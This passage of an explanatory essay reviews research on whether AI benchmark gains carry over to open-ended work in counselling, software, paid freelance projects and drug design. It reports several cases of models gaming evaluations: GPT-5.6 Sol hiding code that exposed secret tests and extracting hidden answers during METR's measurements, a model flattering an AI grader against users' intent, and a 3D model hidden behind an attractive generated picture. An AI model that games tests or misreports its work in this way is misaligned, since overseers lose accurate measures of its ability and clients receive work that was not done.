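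Gregory Kamradt, the foundation's president, replied that a familiar puzzle is a poor test of novelty and that the weak result on one odd game might be a fluke. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had made broader gains on Witness, but much smaller ones than on ARC-AGI-3. He compared this to coding, where models first mastered the popular tests and then became more widely useful as researchers wrote harder ones.

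Both of them may be right. DeepMind's XLand agents became good at unseen games because they had practised on similar ones, and this wasn't considered cheating. If companies have done the same for puzzle games, the models really can play new puzzle games, which is what the score measures. But the score is then weaker evidence that they can do tasks that look nothing like puzzle games. The Witness results are for Opus 5, so they don't show whether Astra's much larger improvement was narrow too.

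### What the games leave out

ARC Prize says Astra has met the standard ARC Prize set, but does not claim that Astra is AGI. It says the games have "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals". They are deterministic because the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, whereas the same drug can help one patient and harm another. They are closed-ended because a designer has built in a definite way to win, and some also have an undo key.

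Because its goals are hidden, ARC-AGI-3 is closer than Go to the work of meeting real needs. A player has to work out what she is supposed to achieve, as a nurse may have to work out what is troubling a patient who can't explain it. But the player knows she has succeeded when the level ends and another begins. A nurse who has guessed wrongly may get no such signal, and what a patient says can mislead her, as when a grieving man says he is fine but isn't.

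In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. He also finds it very good at pleasing an AI grader in ways that may not match the user's intent. This is one reviewer's judgement, based partly on other people's complaints. But the same model had just scored 100% on games that require a player to infer an unstated goal, so skill at inferring goals in puzzles may not extend very far into dealing with people.

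The foundation is more hopeful about science. Its paper calls drug discovery "highly automatable" because the field is mechanistic. It also says that current models can automate a field if they know enough about it and get exact feedback on whether they are correct. Laboratory tests can provide such feedback for some steps in making a drug, but not on whether the drug will help patients.

Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027 to test whether AI can both apply known ideas and come up with new ones.

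### Forecasts about unseen games

Several years before these results, Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, proposed a demonstration that she thought might change a sceptic's mind. Developers would train a system to learn new video games, perhaps platform games, point-and-click adventures and visual novels. They would then see whether it could become decent at a type it had never seen, such as a first-person shooter, within about an hour of play. Ege Erdil, who expected slower progress than Cotra, said that seeing this in 2025 would probably move him substantially towards her view.

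A user of the prediction site Manifold turned her idea into a question, *Will an AI be able to play a type of video game*. The standard was human-level play after an hour, and the deadline was the end of 2025. Forecasters put the probability at 39% in April 2025 and 26% that July. The rules were fairly generous, since success at a single new type of game would be enough. Still, the poor scores of early 2026 give little reason to think that any system passed in time.

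Astra's results a few months later come much closer to meeting Cotra's test. It learned games without being told the rules, in fewer actions than most successful human players. OpenAI also points out that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended, although the model may well have known the first Slay the Spire. In all of these games the computer waits for the player to move, whereas the shooter in Cotra's test runs in real time and would require a system trained on one type of game to cope with a very different one. I would count her test as partly met, since the learning is as quick as she asked for but the jump between types of game is smaller.

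Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, set a broader test for 2028 in the Manifold market *In 2028, will an AI be able to play randomly selected computer games*. Programmers may spend a few days connecting the system to a game but may not let it practise. It must play at least as well as an amateur who is also new to the game, and improve at least about a tenth as fast, in over half of a wide variety of games, including shooters, strategy games and flight simulators. The market's probability was 65% in January 2025, long before any model could play ARC-AGI-3. A later commenter on Manifold was surprised that the probability had once been below 50%, since a game's score is the kind of clear reward that current training methods use well.

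## Does training on checkable tasks improve tasks with no checkable answer?

No program can check whether a language model gave someone good help with a difficult letter to his brother. According to the breadth version of the optimistic argument, a model trained on enough checkable tasks should do well at requests like this too. Researchers can test this by training a model only on problems with checkable answers, then giving it requests without them. The results so far depend a good deal on where the reward comes from and how much training the model has already had.

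### Three ways of giving a reward

Training with a verifiable reward, like the 1s and 0s for algebra problems described earlier, requires a reference answer for each problem. Outside mathematics, the same answer can be worded in many ways, so developers sometimes use a small model to compare responses with the reference. One used in *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 for a match, 0 for a mismatch and −0.5 if it can't find a final answer. Checks like these give a patient explanation and a muddled, rude one the same reward if both end in the right answer.

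A reward model needs no reference answers. Developers show people pairs of responses to the same request, record which one they prefer, and train a model to give the preferred response a higher score. In the usual formula, the gap between two scores predicts how likely people are to prefer one response to the other. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance, and a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response about a 73% chance. The reward model scores each of the language model's responses as a whole, and these scores replace the 1s and 0s.

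A reward model sometimes favours long answers, and it is likely to be least reliable on responses unlike those it learned from. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the language model's responses move away from those it gave before this training. A heavier penalty makes it harder for the language model to exploit the reward model, but also limits how much it can improve.

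A rubric is a list of things a good response should do, written by a person and marked item by item by another model. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a harmful request, where a good response should explain the risk, refuse, cite the relevant rule and offer a safer alternative. If the items count equally, a response that does three of the four earns 0.75. But a rubric can only reward what its writer thought of, so someone writing one for condolence letters would have to decide beforehand what bereaved people want to hear. The model being trained may also learn to produce a stock sentence for each item.

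Jiang and colleagues' own method tries to make open-ended work easier to check, as mathematics is. A model reads a good example response, picks out its main points and chooses a few keywords for each. If the example uses four keywords for a point and a new response uses three of them in the same order, the new response scores 3/4 on that point. Short programs check style, such as length and layout. The method has no reward model, so a response can't score well by exploiting one, but it could contain every keyword in the right order and still give terrible advice.

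They compared these rewards by training a small model on 10,000 open-ended requests. Its average over five tests of open-ended work rose from 9.6 to 28.8 with a reward model, 28.3 with rubrics and 31.1 with their own method. The average is crude because it mixes percentages with marks out of ten, but the pattern is clear enough. Random rewards raised it only to 11.0, so the model needed a score that tracked something about its responses. Which of the other three rewards it got seems to have mattered much less.

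### From mathematics to other subjects

All three methods reward a model's own attempts, but developers can also train a model to imitate solutions written by others. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* by training copies of Qwen3-14B on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned by RL, with a reward for each correct final answer. Others imitated full solutions written by a stronger model.

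The RL copy's average on four maths tests rose from 27.7% to 53.8%, and the better of the two imitators reached 49.8%. The difference between them was much larger on four tests of everyday language, including answering questions in a conversation and following instructions. The RL copy rose from 45.7% to 53.2% on these, while the same imitator fell to 21.1%.

Huan and colleagues summarise such results with a transferability index. They calculate a model's gain on each test relative to its starting score, average these gains within each group of tests, and divide the non-maths group's average by the maths average. The RL copy's relative gains averaged about 176% in maths and 52% in everyday language, so its index was about 29%. Any index above zero counts as transfer.

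The index can be misleading. Nearly nine-tenths of the 52% came from a single test, on which the RL copy rose from 10.0% to 28.2%. Its relative gains on the other three were between 1% and 14%. One imitator got an index of 741% for transfer to other kinds of reasoning, largely because the index divides by the improvement in maths, which was very small for that model. The raw scores are a better guide, and they do favour RL.

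Huan and colleagues found the same advantage for RL across more than 20 models released by other developers. They think RL has this advantage because it changes a model less. On maths problems, the RL copy's word choices differed most from the original model's in words like "but" and "so", which connect steps of reasoning. The imitator's choices had also shifted for many unrelated words.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Breaking Barriers*. They compared 18 publicly available RL-trained models with their pre-RL versions on 16 tests of mathematics, coding, and knowledge of subjects such as law, medicine and finance. On average, the models gained 2.9 percentage points in the subjects they had trained on and lost 3.2 in the others. Results varied widely between models. One coding model gained 30 points in its own subject and lost 23 elsewhere, while a larger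 model from the same family gained about 25 points in both.

Since these models differed in many ways, Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of a small model, one on maths, one on coding and one on general knowledge, with 40,000 problems each. None made a statistically significant overall gain outside its own subject. The maths copy gained about 3 points in maths and lost about 2 elsewhere, and this gap widened during training, then levelled off. Training on maths did help with coding, which Hu and colleagues attribute to a similar style of step-by-step reasoning, but training on maths or coding didn't help with law or medicine. Oddly, the copy trained on general knowledge got better at maths and worse at general knowledge.

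Some of the disagreement between the two studies probably comes from their starting models. Huan and colleagues' own experiment began with a raw model, trained only to predict text, and almost any practice at answering questions might improve such a model. Hu and colleagues deliberately excluded raw models. Their starting models could already hold a conversation and follow simple instructions, so they had less to gain from general practice and perhaps more to lose.

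Hu and colleagues' least favourable results still came from tests with right answers, such as medical exams. A model that gets better at maths but worse at medical exams has failed to transfer its skill to another checkable task. Neither study provides much evidence about requests with no right answer.

### Where to train and what to reward

Yin and colleagues tested this more directly. Developers usually apply answer checks to maths problems and reward models to chat, so earlier comparisons between the two had changed both the training questions and the source of the reward. Yin and colleagues varied each separately and kept everything else as similar as they could, including the number of questions (5,000) and the learning method.

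The questions came from three pools. One contained competition maths problems, such as finding the probability that a four-digit number made from the digits 2, 3, 5 and 7 is odd. Another contained questions from the web with definite answers, mostly in science and engineering. The last contained ordinary chat requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. Chat requests have no reference answers, so only the reward model could score them.

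The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with four billion parameters. The maths test has 500 competition problems, and the coding test has 164 short programming tasks. For the last two columns, an AI judge compares the model's responses to open-ended requests with those of a version of GPT-4, and the score reflects how often the judge prefers the model's response.

| Training questions | Reward | Maths (MATH500) | Coding (HumanEval) | Open-ended (AlpacaEval 2) | Open-ended (Arena-Hard) |
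|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths | Answer check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web | Answer check | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Maths | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Maths and coding scores were nearly the same regardless of how the model was trained. A model trained on chat did about as well at competition maths as one trained on competition maths, although only 4.4% of the chat requests were about mathematics or statistics and the reward model had no access to reference answers. Scores on open-ended tasks differed much more, with the chat-trained model scoring about twice as high on AlpacaEval 2 as the models trained with an answer check.

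More checkable questions did not close the gap. General-Reasoner-4B, an earlier model trained on 46 times as many web questions with checkable answers, scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2. The newer model's score rose from 34.8 with 1,000 chat requests to 61.2 with 5,000. Its maths score was already 76.4 with 1,000 requests and rose by less than 3 points with the other 4,000.

Yin and colleagues suggest that chat training, on tasks such as recommending hotels, may improve algebra because a good reward model may itself recognise sound reasoning. The speed of the gains also suggests that the raw model already had much of the mathematical ability, and that almost any training brought it out. This may have limits. On very hard competition problems, the small model scored 14.3% when trained with an answer check and 11.7% when trained on chat. But in a model twice the size, the chat-trained version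 scored higher, with 15.7% to 13.5%.

Training on checkable tasks improved open-ended work, raising the model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 4.3 to about 30. This is the study's best evidence for the breadth version. But much of the gain may have come from a raw model learning to behave like an assistant. Before training, about a quarter of its Arena-Hard responses ran on until they hit the length limit, compared with 3% after maths training. Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions. Maths training with an answer check raised its AlpacaEval 2 score only from 20.8 to 23.3, and its Arena-Hard score from 26.0 to 27.2. Chat training with a reward model raised them to 35.1 and 45.9.

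The order of training mattered too. When the chat-trained model was then trained on maths with an answer check, its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 61.2 to 52.2, though its Arena-Hard score held up. A developer who wanted both skills could mix the questions. A model trained on half maths and half chat, with the reward model scoring all the answers, got 78.6 in maths and 54.0 on AlpacaEval 2.

### What the asymmetry means for the argument

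Models trained on maths and web questions improved at open-ended requests early on, then levelled off well below models whose reward covered those requests. The early gains give some support to the idea that skill spreads from checkable tasks to open-ended ones. The evidence much more strongly supports the idea that the training method carries over, since developers improved open-ended work by finding a way to score it and training on the score.

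This brings back the problem of writing a reward for grief, which the breadth version was supposed to avoid. Going by Yin and colleagues' results, a developer who wants a good counsellor still needs a way to score counselling, and the available scorer is a reward model, which is only a proxy for good counselling.

The open-ended scores are also proxies. When Yin and colleagues had a second AI judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, mark some of the same models, the chat-trained model's AlpacaEval 2 score dropped from 61.2 to 21.9 and the maths-trained model's from 29.9 to 8.9, so the order stayed the same. The chat-trained model wrote longer responses, but it kept its lead on Arena-Hard after a correction for length and formatting. A reward model and an AI judge may still both favour qualities that have little to do with whether a response helped, and neither measures what happened to the person who asked.

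The breadth version could still be right, because Yin and colleagues tested small models that answered each request without extended reasoning. They acknowledge that they did not study long reasoning or long tasks. A much larger model trained on thousands of kinds of task might transfer more of its skill. But the web questions were more varied than the maths problems and helped only slightly more, which suggests that variety alone won't be enough if every task rewards only a correct final answer.

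The asymmetry is probably less damaging for drug design than for emotional care. A chemist's work includes many questions with definite answers, and the training method made little difference on such questions. A conversation with a widower is harder to divide into questions like these.

### Learning to reason by playing games

Games might teach more than exam questions because a player has to act, see what happens and adjust. Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) built *GlyphBench*, a set of more than 360 games and similar tasks in which a language model sees the board as a grid of text symbols. They trained one copy of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 100 of these tasks at once, another on 100 maths problems and a third on 100 coding problems, all with the same learning method. Like the draughts players in the studies of chess in schools, the maths and coding copies show how much of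 any gain comes simply from more training.

All the models then attempted 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically marked puzzles in areas such as algebra, geometry and graphs. The original model solved 56.0%, the coding copy 59.0%, the maths copy 62.3% and the game-playing copy 63.5%. Playing games improved the model's score by about 7.5 points, only 1.2 more than maths practice did.

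The game-playing copy's small lead appeared only when the models could write answers of up to about 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). With limits of 2,000 or 8,000 tokens the maths copy was ahead, and at 16,000 there was no clear difference. Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained each copy only once, so another round of training might reverse the order. Part of the game-playing copy's improvement over the original model may come from finishing more of its answers within the limit. At the longest limit, the original model ran out of tokens on 22.6% of its attempts, compared with 6.5% for the game-playing copy.

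The benefit didn't extend to every task. On recent maths competitions, the game-playing copy scored 78.4% and the original scored 78.6%. The copy scored lower than the original on one set of real software problems (7.2% against 9.6%) and higher on another (8.9% against 8.0%), but chance could explain either difference.

Training on a hundred games improved the model's performance on puzzles that were not games. Chess lessons seem to have helped children's mathematics less. But the puzzles had checkable answers, so this result doesn't show that the training improves tasks without them. Creus Castanyer and colleagues also note that the puzzles may share skills with the games or overlap with text the model had already read.

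### Seventeen hundred coding tasks

The largest recent gains come from narrower transfer, between different kinds of coding. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) describes training Kimi K2.7 Code, a publicly available model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 tasks written by experts. Of these, 1,000 required changing an existing program and 700 required producing something using the command line. Hidden tests graded the results.

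Their reward gives partial credit, so a model that meets 3 of a task's 12 requirements gets 0.25. A pass-or-fail reward gives the model nothing to learn from when all its attempts at a task fail. If each attempt has a 10% chance of passing, all eight attempts in a group will fail about 43% of the time, and if the chance is 5%, they will all fail about 66% of the time. With partial credit, better failed attempts still score higher than worse ones. The reward falls to zero if any existing feature breaks, so that the model doesn't gain credit by damaging what already worked.

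Mehta and colleagues tested the model on six outside benchmarks before and after training.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After | How it differs from the training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% | Same format |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% | Larger features to build |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% | Same format, unfamiliar harness |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% | Harder tasks, access to the internet |
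| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% | A revision of Terminal-Bench 3 |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% | Builds lasting hours, unfamiliar harness |

The gains range from 4.7 to 20.0 points. In the largest, the model went from finishing 1 of 20 tasks to finishing 5. Each result after training comes from a single run, but chance is unlikely to explain gains on all six benchmarks. The starting scores for DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1 came from public leaderboards. Mehta and colleagues' own run on DeepSWE gave a lower starting score, 26.5%, so the gain there may be larger than the table shows. Their company, Surge AI, supplied the training tasks, so it has an interest in the result, but it collected the tasks before four of the benchmarks came out.

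Mehta and colleagues' explanation of what carried over fits an argument in *AI 2027*, that long tasks contain many smaller ones that use the same skills. When the original model failed a DeepSWE task, its typical attempt still passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. In one task with 20 requirements, it wrote nearly everything correctly but put two functions in the wrong place, and failed 16 of 137 tests. After training, the model put them in the right place and passed every test. Mehta and colleagues read pairs of attempts like these, mostly on tasks that only the trained model had solved. They found that the trained model was more careful to meet every requirement, test what the instructions asked for, protect existing features, and find independent ways of checking its work.

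They call this "a way of finishing work", and it could plausibly help in a chemist's or a nurse's work too. Mehta and colleagues describe earlier work in which their group trained a model on office tasks with no software engineering, and its score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. Training of this kind can also spread bad habits, such as gaming checks, from one task to others.

But every task in the study began with a precise written description of what the model had to deliver, and the model learned to satisfy such descriptions completely. All six tests were coding tests. A man who has lost his wife doesn't arrive with a description like that, and he may not know what he wants from the conversation. Careful habits might help a chatbot remember what he said last week without helping it work out what he needs.

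### Scores that rise together

A model that beats its rivals at mathematics will usually beat them at coding and science questions too. This suggests that one underlying ability contributes to many scores, and an optimist may expect the same ability to help with counselling.

Yin and colleagues' figures show how such a correlation can mislead. They report scores for the raw model and for eight versions of it trained by RL, some of them with mixed questions. Across all nine, the correlation between maths and AlpacaEval 2 scores works out at about 0.75, but without the raw model it is about 0.08. The first figure is high because every kind of training improved the raw model's scores on both tests. Among the trained versions, maths scores are almost no help in predicting which will do best at open-ended requests. Those eight versions do differ consistently in open-ended quality, since their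 AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard scores correlate at about 0.96.

This example covers only eight closely related models, with maths scores between 77.6% and 81.0%. Scores for a wider range of models would probably correlate more strongly, but partly from the same kind of cause, because newer models tend to be larger and to have had more training of every sort. A developer could not tell from the correlation whether more training in mathematics would improve anything else.

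The correlations also cover only tasks that somebody has scored. Wei observed that nearly all the popular benchmarks were easy to check, so the correlations among them are mainly evidence of how models compare on checkable work. Some of what the benchmarks measure must matter elsewhere, because a model that loses track of a long story will be a poor listener. But the model with the best scores may not be the most willing to tell a lonely man something he would rather not hear. To find out, researchers would have to follow up with people who had talked to different models and see whether those who did best had talked to the models with the highest scores.

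## When the score is won, is the work done? Software and paid work

Software is well suited to comparing a score with the purpose behind it. Automatic tests provide the score, but people also want code that other programmers can maintain and customers will use, and researchers have measured some of that too. Sutskever was puzzled by the gap between test scores and economic effect, and these studies show several places where it appears.

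### Passing the tests and passing review

In *Research Update* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, describes an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet that attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. Anyone can propose a change to such a project, and its maintainers decide whether to merge it (add it to the program). The tasks had taken the projects' own programmers 1.3 hours on average.

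The agent passed the hidden tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of its submissions, including four that had passed, and judged none ready to merge. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting rules, and one didn't properly do what the task asked. METR estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to repair a passing submission, roughly a third of the time the whole task took.

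Four submissions is a small sample, and the reviewers did not work on the projects. METR's larger study, *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), fixed both problems. (A "PR", or pull request, is a proposed change.) Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models, the newest from late 2025. The changes addressed 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark that uses real bug reports and feature requests. METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each change.

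METR also included 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% became an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this correction, acceptance rates averaged about 24 percentage points below test scores. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

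Some of the rejected changes were untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something elsewhere in the program or failed to fix the reported problem, so the tests had missed real faults as well as poor style. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that programmers often write tests to check one particular change, and these may fail a different solution that works. METR found overly strict tests for only 1 of the 27 problems it checked, so the errors in its sample were mostly tests passing changes they should have failed.

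METR does not claim that the models cannot pass review. Each had one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and tries again. METR also thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults.

### One model, three measurements

METR's best-known measure of AI ability is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length means how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR fits a curve to the model's success rate as tasks get longer and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

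METR's (2026) estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating. In some attempts, the model's early submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard setup.

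Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It cheats on five, and of the other five it succeeds on three and fails on two. If METR counts cheating as failure, the model's success rate is 30%, and its horizon is probably below 16 hours. If METR counts cheating as success, the rate is 80%. If METR discards the cheating attempts, the rate is three out of five, or 60%. In the last two cases, the horizon is probably above 16 hours.

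Discarding attempts that involved cheating also left METR with no data for GPT-5.6 Sol on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. As a result, the 95% confidence interval around 71 hours ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR's usual method, which counts cheating as failure, gave 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40.

Someone who needed the work done would count a stolen answer as a failure. But the model might have solved some of those tasks legitimately if it had been unable to cheat, so 11.3 hours may understate its ability. A company that looked only at the scores would get 270 hours, which is a good example of Goodhart's law. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend, it thought GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of the best models at software and research tasks.

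### From more code to more software

Even honest, well-written code is only an early step towards a program that somebody uses. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Developers who used all three kinds of tool (autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone) made about 180% more commits (saved sets of changes). They worked on about 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases, the packaged versions that users can install.

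People who adopt a new tool may produce more only because they are in a busy period. Demirer and colleagues checked this by looking at Docker, a programming tool that doesn't use AI. Docker adopters' commits rose by only about 23% in the long run, compared with 109% for adopters of AI agents that work alongside the developer.

They explain the falling gains with the idea of weak links. Each stage of software production combines the previous stage's output with human effort, such as reviewing or testing, and neither can easily replace the other. The usual formula gives a stage's output as (0.75·X⁻³ + 0.25·H⁻³) raised to the power −1/3, where X is the previous stage's output and H is the human effort at this stage, both measured relative to their levels before AI. The weights and the power of −3 follow from values that Demirer and colleagues estimated. If H stays at 1, even unlimited code (an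 infinite X) raises the next stage's output only to about 1.59, a gain of 59%.

The table starts from the measured rise in lines of code for autocomplete and applies the formula five times, with human effort unchanged.

| Stage | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, formula | Agents working alongside, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | starting point | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +54% | +187% |
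| Commits | +36% | +30% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +13% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +20% |

The formula's close match to the autocomplete results is not an independent test, because Demirer and colleagues chose its values to fit those results. The results for agents are more informative. Agents raised commits and pull requests by much more than the formula predicts, which suggests that they also help with stages after writing code.

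New software doesn't necessarily find users either. The number of new apps on Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total number of ratings new apps received in their first three months did not rise. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. On Google's and Chrome's stores, total downloads of new products were flat or falling.

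The apps may be poor, or they may be good apps that people hadn't discovered yet, and Demirer and colleagues cannot tell which. Downloads are also only a proxy for usefulness, and they leave out software that companies write for themselves. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) similarly cautions that the rise in public coding activity does not establish how much more usable software now exists.

Slow adaptation probably explains part of the shortfall. In Eastwood's MIT Sloan article, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer attributes the shortfall to ways of working that predate AI, and suggests smaller teams and more people on the final stages. If he is right, releases could catch up somewhat even if the models don't improve.

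### Engineering without a finding

Scientific research is harder to score than software, because a researcher has to decide what would count as an answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. They gave each question to an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for running the model and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed what the agents wrote.

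The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had proposed ideas much like the authors' own, but dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

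The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, never got an acceptance, and received many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. They responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction. A model can work its way through failing tests partly because a failed test often points to the fault, whereas a reviewer who calls an experiment unprincipled leaves the researcher to think of a better one. This may be why criticism helped the agents less than a believer in the breadth version might have hoped.

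The study covers only two papers. The reviewers knew AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Two of the researchers, Narayanan and Kapoor, had already argued that the easily scored parts of a profession are a poor guide to the rest. But a second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, failed in much the same way.

Papers written by people also often fail review, sometimes by bad luck. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees judge the same submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. One rejection is therefore weak evidence about a borderline paper, but a paper that confident experts score 1 and 2 out of 6 is not borderline.

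### Office tasks and whole commissions

Two benchmarks compare AI with professionals in a wider range of paid work, and they give very different impressions. OpenAI's GDPval, released in 2025, covers 44 occupations, with tasks such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experienced people from the same occupation compare the model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that these graders had rated GPT-5.2's work as good as the professional's or better in 70.9% of comparisons.

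The Remote Labor Index contains 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Scale AI, which built the index with the Center for AI Safety, says the median project takes a professional about 11.5 hours and is worth $200. Human evaluators again decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. GPT-5.2 met that standard on 2.5% of projects.

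Project length is probably a poor explanation. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. The type of work seems to matter more. GDPval tasks mostly involve producing documents, spreadsheets and slides, whereas many of the freelance projects require 3D models or video made with professional graphics software, which agents still use poorly.

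Whole commissions can also go wrong in more ways. One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned around a different stone, with a 3D model and realistic pictures in two colours of gold. If a job has five parts and a model gets each right 60% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all five right about 8% of the time.

A good-looking result may also hide work that wasn't properly done. When GPT-5.5 was asked for a floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom, it supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen.

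Neither benchmark covers a whole job. The tasks begin after someone has turned the client's wishes into a brief. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect scores on both to rise with real usefulness, but they say the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to show that AI can take over a profession.

### Which gaps are closing

The newest models complete far more of the freelance projects. The best result on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5% at its launch, and less than a year later the Center for AI Safety put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%, or about 38 of the 240 projects. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1%.) Some of the improvement came from better software around the models, including an AI critic that sent work back for revision, but a client would benefit from that software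 too.

Programmers also seem to be getting more help from AI. In a METR trial, early-2025 tools made experienced developers 19% slower. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) indicates that newer models speed developers up, but the size of the gain is uncertain because METR no longer considers its trial method reliable.

It is less clear that the gap between passing tests and passing review has narrowed. In METR's study of maintainers, acceptance rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was only weakly significant and mostly disappeared when METR looked at just the leading models. Later models did improve in that more of their rejected changes failed only on code quality. *Are LLMs not getting better?* argues from the same data that acceptance stopped rising, but five models, none newer than late 2025, are too few to establish that.

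Benchmarks from 2026 suggest that getting code through review was still a serious obstacle. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) describes a test by the AI company Cognition of whether maintainers would merge a model's code. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded on 13.4% of the hardest tasks, though Cognition chose those tasks for their difficulty. Ehrenberg (2026) reports that on Senior SWE-Bench, the top three models each produced a "tasteful" solution at the first attempt 34.7% of the time. GPT-5.5 did so 29.5% of the time, so the newer models were only slightly ahead.

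AI tools still raise releases much less than commits. Autocomplete raised releases by 10%, about 28% of its gain in commits. Agents that work alongside developers raised releases by 20%, but this was only about 19% of their gain in commits. Agents that work alone cannot publish releases, so Demirer and colleagues report no such figure for them. The researchers think the gap may narrow as AI takes over more of the later stages.

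Automatic scoring of the freelance projects has become less accurate as the models have improved. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to match human evaluators on four earlier models, which had an average success rate of 3.3%. On two newer models, the judge greatly overestimated their success rates, giving GPT-5.5 17.9% when human evaluators gave it 6.3%, and Opus 4.8 18.8% when they gave it 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

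The Center thinks the judge failed because it couldn't use the professional software well enough to inspect the work, so it would miss a fake like the bathroom picture. The AI critic may also have contributed, since if an agent revises its work until one AI approves it, another is likely to approve it too.

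## Drug design: predicted molecules, tested medicines

A programmer can test software in seconds and a maintainer can review a change in an afternoon, but a drug company usually waits years to learn whether a molecule helps patients. Nearly all of AI's successes in drug design have come before that wait begins.

### From a target to a medicine

Most drugs are small molecules that attach to a protein in the body, the drug's target, and change what it does. A company starts by choosing a target that it thinks drives a disease. Its chemists look for molecules that bind to the target, then alter the most promising ones so that they bind more tightly, resist being broken down by the liver and avoid binding to other proteins. The company tests the best candidate on animals and then on people in three phases.

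| Step | What decides success | Wait for a result | Quick score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a target | Whether patients improve when a drug acts on it | Years | No |
| Find molecules that bind | Binding tests in the laboratory | Days or weeks | Yes |
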